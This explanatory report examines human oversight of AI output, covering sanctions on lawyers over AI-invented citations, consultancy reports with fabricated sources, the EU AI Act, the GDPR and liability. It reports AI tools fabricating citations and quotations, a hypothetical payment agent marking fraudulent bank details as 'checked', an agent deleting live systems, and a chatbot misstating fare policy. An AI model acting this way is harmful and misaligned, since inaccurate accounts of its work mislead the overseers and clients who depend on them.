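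In July, in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) ordered Rollo and the firm to explain why she should not sanction them. She wrote that a lawyer cannot meet the duty to check by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". In November she ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 and spared the firm because of its policy and training. That outcome rewards firms for having such safeguards but gives them less reason to find out whether anyone follows the policy and training.

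A second check also failed at Sullivan & Cromwell, one of New York's best-known law firms. In April 2026 it apologised to a bankruptcy court for a filing that contained material invented by AI. Opposing lawyers had found the errors. The firm's training told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything", according to The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026). Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that the lawyers had not followed the firm's AI policy and that a separate review of citations missed the errors.

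### Five signatures and no check

More signatures do not necessarily mean more checking. In a Kansas patent case, five lawyers signed filings that contained invented and misrepresented authorities. One had used ChatGPT while under personal stress and never checked the citations. His partners had not read the motion, and an associate who read it made only a few changes, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider (2026). In February 2026 the US District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five had broken Rule 11. It penalised only some of them, with sanctions totalling $12,000.

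Each of the five lawyers could assume that another had opened the cases. Holding every signer responsible should discourage that assumption, but it could mean paying five lawyers to look up the same citations. In an opinion described by ComplexDiscovery, Senior Judge Stephen Glickman rejected the idea that every lawyer named on a brief must personally check every citation. He would make each associate responsible for the citations in the section they drafted. This costs less and makes clear who should have checked, although a drafter who trusted the AI while writing may trust it again while checking.

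### Reports without an opponent

No opposing lawyer checks the footnotes in a consultant's report. In 2025 Deloitte delivered a report to Australia's employment department on the automated system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited publications that did not exist. It also attributed an invented quotation to a court judgment about the Robodebt scheme.

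Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model and agreed to return the final instalment of its fee. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. That may be true, but a client pays for evidence as well as conclusions, and a reader who finds invented sources has good reason to doubt the rest.

A similar case emerged in Canada. *The Independent*, a news site in Newfoundland and Labrador, reported in November 2025 that a health workforce plan Deloitte had prepared for the province cited research papers that did not exist. The plan cost nearly C$1.6 million. Deloitte said it had used AI selectively to support a small number of citations and stood by the recommendations. The plan came out before the Australian case became public, so it does not show that the firm ignored a warning.

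In both cases an outsider found the errors after the client had accepted the work. Rudge knew the field well enough to recognise that a colleague had never written the book attributed to her, but few reports are read by someone with that knowledge.

### When checking takes longer than doing the work

Banks worry about reviewers who stop paying attention. In June 2026, American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* described a Wolters Kluwer survey that asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety arrangements.

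| Greatest human risk | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Automation bias | 34% |
| Misaligned incentives | 27% |
| Skills gap | 21% |
| "Shadow AI" (staff using AI without approval) | 17% |

The top two answers are connected because, as Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer points out, employees rewarded for speed will probably defer to the AI. However, the survey measures what bankers fear, and a bank could give the same answers whether its reviewers catch nearly every error or almost none.

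Careful reviewers create a different problem, because they can use up all the time that the AI saved. Patrick Hall of George Washington University gives the hypothetical example of an AI that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long the work would otherwise take. Counting only staff time, the AI saves labour when

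v + r < h + w

where v is the time needed to check the AI's draft, r is the time spent repairing it, h is the time a person would need to write it, and w is the time needed to check that person's draft.

Suppose a loan officer would take eight hours to prepare the file and a colleague would take two hours to review it. The old method then takes ten hours, and using the AI's draft takes at least 11. A bank that left out the colleague's review would conclude that the AI wastes three hours, when the loss is one. If the bank tells the person checking the AI's draft to finish in an hour, it will appear to save nine hours, but only by giving up most of the checking. Hall warns that companies have a commercial reason to report the three minutes and leave out the verification.

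How long a review takes depends on what the reviewer has to check. A stated income with a linked payslip is as quick to check as the linked court papers in the debt cases. But to be sure that no debt is missing from the draft, she may have to read every bank statement, which is most of the original job. AI drafting therefore saves the least time where an omission would matter. As in the earlier cost model, the bank could reserve full reviews for loans where an error would be expensive.

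Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted in the same article, suggests planting errors, rotating reviewers and appointing a weekly "AI skeptic". Planted errors have some experimental support, as described earlier, but the skeptic role still needs to be tested.

### Customer service brings people back

Nobody signs a chatbot's answer before the customer reads it, but the company may still have to honour that answer, as Air Canada did. Customers notice many of the failures themselves, which may be why some companies changed their approach fairly quickly.

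Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and the company began hiring again so that customers could always reach a person. Klarna kept using the assistant, and by November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. The AI answers routine questions, and people take the harder ones.

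In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot that, by its account, had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted it still needed the roles and let the staff keep them. The staff continued to take calls alongside the automated service.

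The share of calls a bot handles can exaggerate how much work it removes. Suppose it resolves the 60% of calls that would take a person three minutes each and leaves the 40% that take 12. Staff would answer 60% fewer calls, but their workload would fall by only 27%. The remaining work would also be harder because staff would have fewer easy calls to recover on.

### What surveys of checking can't show

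Many organisations do not check everything their AI writes. In a McKinsey survey published in March 2025, 27% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said employees reviewed all its output before use. A similar share said employees checked 20% of it or less. In a McKinsey survey from November 2025, about two thirds of the companies getting the most value from AI had a defined process for deciding when a person must validate its output, compared with less than a quarter of the others.

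McKinsey's survey doesn't show that checking makes AI profitable, because companies that manage AI well in other ways may also be more likely to write down a review process. The survey also relied on what respondents said about their own employers, and an executive may know that a policy exists without knowing whether anyone follows it.

When they filed their faulty briefs, Richards Layton and Sullivan & Cromwell could both have truthfully told a survey that they had a defined process, and the survey would have counted them among the careful firms. Sandle (2026), in *Checking, checking*, warns organisations against treating human oversight as a guaranteed safeguard. To find out whether its process works, a company has to measure what share of errors its checks catch.

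### Which errors a signature deters

Court records show only the errors that lawyers missed. American lawyers file millions of documents a year, and a lawyer who finds an invented case in her draft deletes it without telling anyone. The duty to sign may prevent many errors that never appear in Charlotin's database.

Holding signers responsible probably works best against risks they know they are taking. Suppose a brief has 20 citations, each takes five minutes to check, and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. Checking costs $500. If a $3,000 fine were her only concern, she would check only if she thought she had more than about a 17% chance of being fined for not checking. Few lawyers would put it that high, so the threat of suspension, public embarrassment and lost clients must be most of what makes them check. A lawyer who is convinced that the tool is reliable will think the chance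 is close to zero, so even a much larger fine would hardly change her behaviour.

Courts have more influence over what lawyers do after someone finds an error than before. Vaquill reports that in February 2026 a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. The prospect of leniency gives lawyers a reason to admit mistakes promptly, but it doesn't keep those mistakes out of filings.

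A false description of a real case is harder to catch than an invented case, which anyone with a legal database can expose by searching for it. Somebody has to read the real case, and a lawyer who only confirms that it exists will feel that she has checked it. Some courts now require more than a signature. A 2026 state rule cited by UNC Law Library requires filers to verify that their authorities exist and "are accurately cited". The rule may remind a lawyer to check the cases, although she already certified much the same thing by signing.

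Omissions are even harder to catch. If the AI leaves out the strongest precedent against the client, the lawyer can verify every citation in the draft and never learn of it. Her opponent will probably raise it in reply, but a borrower has much less reason to mention a debt missing from the loan file.

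## What does the law require of the human overseer?

Under Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has checked it, but the rule places no duty on the company that built her AI tool. The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between a system's provider and its deployer. The provider, which develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The deployer, which uses the system, must find suitable overseers and support them.

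These duties cover "high-risk" systems. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates loan applicants, and AI safety components in products such as surgical robots.

### What the system must allow

Article 14 of the Act covers the design. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. So far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must enable the overseer to:

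- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

For example, a recruiter using a hiring tool might need to know that it processes foreign qualifications poorly, see why it ranked an applicant low, and be able to interview that applicant anyway.

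Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the second item makes the Act the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They warn that providers may treat this item as a duty to display a notice. A notice would probably achieve little, since the doctors in the Pakistani trial did much worse with faulty advice even after 20 hours of training in AI.

Automation bias is also the only bias that the Act names, which could encourage providers to make overseers too distrustful of the system. If the interface repeatedly warns that the system's output may be wrong, the overseer may reject good recommendations. Those wrong overrides would harm the deployer and the people affected. In the Joint Research Centre's hiring experiment, some professionals overrode a fair model to favour their own nationality.

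### Two people for a face match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it. In the Detroit case, a single examiner picked Robert Williams from 243 candidates.

The rule requires two people to check separately, but it does not require them to use different evidence, so both may compare the same two photographs. The second check adds little if both people mistake the same resemblances for a match.

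EU or national lawmakers can also exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities from the two-person rule if they consider it disproportionate. These authorities can arrest or deport someone because of a false match.

Article 26 gives suspects some further protection when police search recorded footage. Police may not rely solely on the system's output for a decision that harms someone's legal position, and they must record each use in the case file. They normally need authorisation from a court or a similar authority within 48 hours, but not for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence. That exception seems to cover the typical search, in which detectives have a camera image but no name.

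### What the deployer must supply

The deployer's main duty is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works. A deployer with reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers before using the system on them, and deployers must tell people when a listed system makes or assists decisions that affect them.

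The Act leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and sets no limit on how many cases one person may review, even though workload is one cause of missed errors. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the provider must make overseers aware of automation bias, but the deployer controls their working hours, workload and training. They argue that a court could reasonably read the two articles together and hold the deployer responsible for the causes it controls.

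Proving a breach would still be difficult. A single bad decision is rarely enough to prove automation bias, because careful people also make mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look for signs of inattention in the times recorded for each decision. Approvals logged 1.2 seconds apart, the average journalists reported at Cigna, would be strong evidence.

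Deployers need to keep the system's automatic logs for only six months unless its purpose or another law requires longer. That could be too short for cases like Michigan's, where some people waited more than three years for the agency to withdraw a fraud charge.

### Later dates and missing standards

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for the listed high-risk uses on 2 August 2026, but a law that came into force six days earlier postponed them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets these dates:

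| Systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and exams | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | Compliance by 2 August 2030 |

Other systems already on the market when the rules begin stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. A company that buys a recruitment tool in early 2027 could therefore use it for years without appointing an overseer who meets the requirements of Article 26, though other laws would still apply.

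The same regulation weakened an existing training duty for all AI systems. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", but now have to take measures to support its development.

Legislators postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, its system is legally presumed to comply. The Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the AI standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. They then took exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026 (CEN and CENELEC, 2025).

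By October 2026 only one of the AI Act standards, on quality management, was finished. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the main drafts still in development that summer. They cover risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias, datasets and conformity assessment (checking that a system meets the rules).

Consultation on the human oversight draft ended in Germany on 7 October. The contents list of the edition from DIN, the German standards body, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring, and includes clauses on overload and "Testing for automation bias". Spain's AI agency, AESIA (2025), has issued its own recommendations on human oversight for organisations that need guidance before the standards are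 published.

### When a score is the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

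In December 2023, in a case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a bank to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The word "solely" seems to make this easy, because the bank could then argue that a person had decided.

SCHUFA scored people on how likely they were to repay their debts and sold the scores to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that the lender had made the decision.

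The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the applicant might never have got an explanation, because the lender had made the final decision but did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, while SCHUFA knew but could say it had made no decision.

As Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment, a decision counts as automated if it rested on the score, even if the person responsible had the power to decide otherwise. A company could therefore give a trained overseer full authority, as the AI Act requires, and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR if she nearly always follows the score.

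The court set no percentage for how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it. Frequent agreement is weak evidence by itself, since a careful loan officer will usually agree with an accurate score. The files in which other evidence contradicted the score would be more informative. If the officer followed the score in almost all of those, her involvement made little difference.

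### Britain and the American states

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The change took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations can now automate most significant decisions if they inform the people affected, let them comment on and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

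The British law treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so rubber-stamping by a person does not count. But it lets more organisations automate first and involve a person only when somebody objects. The low appeal rates described earlier suggest that many people never object.

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. State and city rules differ a good deal in what they require of the human overseer.

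| Place and subject | Main duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, health insurance | A qualified clinician, not an AI, must decide to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity | In force since January 2025 |
| Arizona, health insurance | A medical director must review such denials individually and use independent judgement | In force since July 2026 |
| Illinois, employment | Employers must not use AI in ways that discriminate, and must disclose its use | In force since January 2026 |
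| New York City, hiring | Employers must have certain tools audited for bias every year and notify applicants | Enforced since July 2023 |
| California, significant decisions | Businesses must give notice and information, and usually an opt-out or a human appeal | Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado, significant decisions | People can seek human review after an adverse decision | Begins on 1 January 2027 |

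The insurance laws require the most of the reviewer. In California, the clinician must consider the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, which would be hard to do when issuing denials in batches. But neither state sets a minimum review time, so a regulator would have to show that a hurried clinician had not actually considered the case.

The Illinois and New York City rules mainly cover the tool and its results. That makes sense for discrimination, which a recruiter can rarely detect in a single shortlist.

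California's rules on significant decisions apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. The rules do not apply to a business whose reviewers meet this test, so businesses have a strong incentive to claim that theirs do.

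### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argued that these policies give people a task they cannot reliably perform.

The policies assume that officials can recognise when an algorithm is wrong and override it. Green replies that people in experiments follow bad advice and reject good advice, and that explaining the algorithm's advice does not reliably solve the problem. The evidence described earlier mostly supports him, but the law students who reviewed debt cases and Michigan's second review of fraud findings are exceptions. The evidence does not justify concluding that people can never oversee an algorithm, but Green's argument requires only that an agency should not assume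 without evidence that its oversight works.

He then argues that the policies legitimise flawed tools. Because an official has the final say, an agency can adopt an algorithm that it would otherwise have to fix or abandon, and can blame the official when something goes wrong. Britain's benefits department was partly reassured by the official's role when it found that its fraud model selected people unevenly. But nobody can observe what a government would have done if it couldn't promise human review. Australia introduced Robodebt while removing most of the human checks, so governments do not always need that promise to adopt a bad system.

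Green concludes that the burden of proof should shift to the agency, which should have to show, before using an algorithm, that the tool is suitable for the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public should be able to examine this justification before anyone approves the system.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the AI Act already requires capable oversight, not just someone's presence, because Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". On their reading, a provider that displays a warning without checking whether it works has not done enough. An overseer's approval of every output would then be evidence of a breach, and the agency could not use her presence to defend the tool.

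This is a good answer to the charge that the law accepts rubber-stamping, but it depends on someone being able to tell effective oversight from ineffective oversight. With fairness, people may not even agree on what the right answer is. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring tool whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's. If the tool selects four of ten men and three of ten women, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the promise. The overseer might still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not depend on the provider's threshold.

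Some systems may also avoid Article 14. A provider can assess its own product as not high-risk if, for example, the product is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that the person may defer to the system anyway. The provider must document its assessment, and authorities can ask to see it, but nobody has to approve it before the product goes on sale.

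Another reply to Green is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors, such as giving a benefit claimant a hearing. Green's proposal can allow for this, since an agency could justify a hearing on the grounds that claimants should be heard, without claiming that it protects them against a faulty tool.

Defenders of automation might also object that Green sets a higher standard for a new tool than for the officials it would replace. If those officials make more mistakes than the tool, a long approval process could do harm. The fairest version of his test would compare the proposed tool and its overseers with the existing service on the same cases.

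### Does any rule require a catch rate?

None of these rules requires an organisation to measure what share of an AI's errors its overseers catch. The AI Act requires the technical documentation to state how accurate the system should be, but requires no equivalent figure for the person checking it. New York City's audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups, but do not test the recruiter who uses it.

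An inspector may therefore have little more than a checklist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) suggests that it might cover whether the overseer has learned about automation bias and had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. A hospital could tick every box and still have doctors who accept wrong diagnoses from an AI system. The researchers warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant.

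The alternative is to watch overseers at work for a set period and count how often they spot bad outputs and override them correctly. Langer and colleagues acknowledge that such tests require money and specialist skills, that the results may not apply to other workplaces, and that an organisation might have to repeat the tests whenever its software or staff changed. They suggest combining the two methods, using tests where a checklist leaves doubt. Laux and Ruschemeier call testing every oversight arrangement a possible "gold standard" but doubt that legislators would impose the expense on all high-risk systems.

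For simple decisions, testing a reviewer could have a modest cost. At $4 a review, as in the insurance example, checking 5,000 claims of which 2% were wrong would cost $20,000. Those 100 errors would be enough to estimate a 60% catch rate to within about ten percentage points. Putting the same 100 errors among only 1,000 claims would cut the cost to $4,000, but would probably overstate the reviewer's catch rate because people miss fewer errors when errors are common. Testing would cost much more in medicine or hiring, where experts might first have to agree on the correct answers.

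A legal minimum would also need a limit on wrong overrides, or an overseer could score well by rejecting almost everything.

Regulators already set this kind of standard for airport screeners, whom they test with the planted weapons described earlier. The European draft's clause on testing for automation bias could lead to a similar standard for AI overseers if the final version includes a pass mark.

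## Who answers when the AI and its overseer both fail?

An overseer who had passed such a test would still miss some errors, and somebody has to bear the loss when she does.

Suppose a company that handles property sales is holding a home buyer's €40,000 deposit. A fraudster posing as the seller emails new bank details. The company's AI agent enters the new account, prepares the payment and describes the details as checked. An employee approves it, and the money disappears. She has 480 payments to approve in an eight-hour day, which leaves one minute for each, and phoning a seller to confirm a new account takes five minutes. A software vendor configured the agent, and an AI laboratory trained the model behind it.

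### Who knew what

Nobody can sue the agent, which isn't a legal person and owns nothing. The buyer could consider a claim against any of the other four.

| Party | What it knew | What it controlled | What the buyer would have to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | The agent's summary, but not the email behind it | Whether this payment went out | She owed the buyer a duty of care, and a reasonable person in her position would have stopped the payment |
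| Employer | The workload, and any earlier near misses | Staffing, time per payment, and whether staff phone sellers | It broke its contract to keep the deposit safe, was careless itself, or must answer for its employee's carelessness |
| Vendor | How it had set up the warnings | Whether a changed bank account triggered an extra check | It owed a duty to someone who wasn't its customer, and a careful vendor's check would have prevented the loss |
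| Laboratory | That false documents can mislead its model, but nothing about this payment | Training, testing and published warnings | A flaw in the model caused the loss, despite the choices that three other parties made afterwards |

The claims get harder to prove further down the table. The buyer has a contract with the employer and can show that her deposit went to a stranger, so she may not need to know how the agent works. Employers also generally have to pay for harm their staff carelessly cause at work. A claim against the laboratory would require technical evidence that she doesn't have, and the laboratory could reply that the vendor should have added a check. So she would probably sue the employer, which could then try to recover the money from the vendor.

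### The moral crumple zone

The law may hold the employer liable while others blame the employee. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the employee to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology. This can happen by accident or by design.

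One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. After an automatic shutdown, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators, facing many alarms at once, thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted, and newspapers blamed human error.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level that mattered, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that set off the shutdown and chosen to keep the reactor running. A presidential commission described these wider problems, yet wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor.

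In the payment case, the employee's name is on the approval, while the target of 480 payments a day is in a staffing plan that an investigator may never request. The idea of a crumple zone doesn't settle how much blame she deserves, because an operator can have little control over a system and still be careless. The test driver in the Tempe crash, for example, was the only person charged but had also been inattentive.

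The employer usually pays the compensation, so the greater risks for an employee are dismissal, professional discipline or, in the worst cases, prosecution. A court may award the buyer her €40,000 without ever examining whether the employer treated its reviewer fairly.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias raised a different worry in *The responsibility gap* (2004), that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed. He started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives.

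For ordinary products, the manufacturer passes control to the user through the instructions. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible because he knew how candles behave, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. A machine that keeps learning after its sale upsets this arrangement because it changes its own rules, so the user can't predict its behaviour from the manual and the manufacturer can't predict it either. Matthias imagined a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. Because the lift learns by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable even if it was designed well.

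Matthias also considered having a human expert verify every result, using the example of a machine that diagnoses lung cancer. He rejected this because the machine was meant for places that had no expert, and it would be unnecessary if an expert were always available. Employers have since adopted a cheaper arrangement, in which a person can approve the results but has no time to verify them.

The main objection to Matthias is that somebody chose to use the machine. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, point out that when an agent deletes a company's live systems, people have already defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. They blame some of the confusion on the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that works without a prompt at every step, while philosophers following Kant use it for a being that can adopt its own moral principles.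 An agent that is autonomous in the engineers' sense can't take over anybody's moral responsibility.

Matthias anticipated part of this in a footnote, allowing that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such a lift without proper warnings. His defenders can reply that choosing to use a system with a known error rate is different from being to blame for a particular error nobody could foresee.

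That reply works better for blame than for compensation. A company can owe the buyer her money even if nobody there is to blame. The reply also depends on the error being unforeseeable, and criminals have been sending false bank details for years. Many of today's agents run on models whose training ended before release, so the manufacturer can test the model that customers will use, though not in every situation.

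Medsker and Virmani still think agents create a serious problem, because no single party controls the whole chain of events and an agent can act faster than a person can intervene. For the buyer, this is mostly a problem of proof, because she knows several organisations made choices that contributed to her loss but not which choice was decisive.

### The Air Canada ruling

A claimant can sometimes win without explaining how the AI went wrong. Jake Moffatt did so in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death, Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied in time, but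 the airline gave no refund.

Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and careless, and that relying on it was reasonable and caused a loss. A screenshot of the chat supplied much of the evidence. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

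The airline also lost two points because it supplied no evidence. It relied on its contract terms without producing them, and it disputed the size of the discount without showing what the fare should have been. The tribunal assumed that better evidence would not have helped the airline.

This was a small claim that the airline defended poorly, and the tribunal's decisions don't bind courts. The reasoning still fits the payment case well, because the employer couldn't blame its agent for the lost deposit any more than Air Canada could blame its chatbot. But the ruling is little help against a vendor or laboratory, because Moffatt dealt directly with the company that ran the chatbot and sued nobody else.

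### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes it easier to claim against the companies behind an AI system. It treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as its manufacturer, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains, so the vendor could be liable even if it bought the model from a laboratory.

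The directive addresses much of Matthias's worry about machines that learn. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. Manufacturers normally escape liability if the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if it came from software or updates still within their control. They still have a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time.

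Claimants also get help proving their case. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose the evidence it has, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

An overseer's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes to an injured third party. If an AI agent orders the wrong dose of a medicine, a nurse approves it and the patient is harmed, the manufacturer owes the patient just as much even if the nurse should have noticed the error. But if the overseer is also the victim, as when a driver is hurt crashing an assisted car, the court may reduce the award because the driver was partly at fault.

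None of this helps the home buyer, because the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of data, with exceptions for things people use for work. It does not cover a lost deposit, or many of the harms from office AI, such as a refused loan or a missed job.

The 27 member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. By about August, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another 12 had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Claimants generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so if their country is late, they may have to rely on its older law.

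National laws will also differ on some points, such as whether manufacturers can avoid liability by showing that science could not have revealed the defect. Finland plans to keep rejecting this defence, while Germany will keep allowing it for most products.

### The law the Commission withdrew

A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, might have helped the home buyer more. It would have covered claims based on fault, including those for financial loss where national law allows them. In some cases, courts could have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

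In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to revive AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialist and Green members want AI companies to be liable for harm, as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules, some of which have yet to take effect.

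Kokalari has a point about timing, since nobody yet knows how well those parts will work. But the AI Act mainly lets authorities supervise and fine companies. It gives the home buyer no right to compensation, and a fine on the vendor wouldn't return her deposit.

### Claims in the United States

American claimants depend mostly on older state law. To win a negligence claim, the buyer would have to prove that the defendant owed her a duty, acted carelessly and so caused her loss. In a product liability claim, she would allege that the software had a manufacturing fault, an unsafe design or inadequate warnings. Courts disagree about when software counts as a product. Many states apply an "economic loss rule", which often blocks both kinds of claim when the only harm is financial. Again, her best claim would probably be under her contract with the company that held the deposit.

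People with physical injuries have a better chance in court, as the jury's verdict against Tesla suggests. Discrimination law may offer another way to sue a software vendor, as in *Mobley v. Workday*.

### Contracts and insurance

Contracts often decide who finally pays. Software suppliers commonly limit their liability to roughly what the customer paid them over the past year. Suppose the employer accepted such a limit and pays the vendor €12,000 a year. After refunding the buyer's €40,000, the employer could recover at most €12,000 from the vendor, even if the vendor's missing check was the main cause. The vendor may have accepted a similar limit from the laboratory. The deployer then bears most of the risk of a system it didn't build and may not be able to inspect.

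The Product Liability Directive bars companies from using such terms against an injured person, but they can still divide the cost among themselves. Reed Smith advises them to check that their contracts clearly assign responsibility for safety updates and give them access to the information they would need to defend against a claim.

Consumers can also bear the risk when they use their own agents. *"You don't want rogue agents"* (Hong, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase blocks outside agents that log in with a customer's credentials. The bank has also warned customers that they will bear the losses if they give an agent those credentials, according to ActuIA. Such a customer is the deployer, the overseer and the victim. The German bank Scalable Capital limits the danger in advance by requiring customers to approve every trade an AI assistant proposes and by preventing the assistant from making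 payments or withdrawing money.

Insurance could spread these losses, but insurers have started to exclude AI. Since January 2026, standard wording from the insurance-data company Verisk has allowed American insurers to exclude generative AI claims from general liability policies. Those policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so the employer in the payment case would depend more on its professional or crime insurance. An AI exclusion there could leave it without cover. The employer would still owe the buyer, but a small company would be more likely to be unable to pay.

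### What records would settle the question

To find out why the payment went through, an investigator would need to know what the employee saw, how long she looked at it and how many other payments were waiting. Few rules require anyone to record all of this.

| Record | What it could show | Who must keep or publish it |
|---|---|---|
| System log | What the agent did, and when | In the EU, deployers of high-risk systems must keep automatic logs for at least six months once the postponed rules apply |
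| Reviewer's screen and viewing time | Whether she could have spotted the fraud | No general duty. For remote biometric identification, the AI Act will require logs that identify the people who verified a match |
| Override rate | How often reviewers reject the AI's output | No general duty. Doctronic must report its doctors' rate of agreement to Utah every month |
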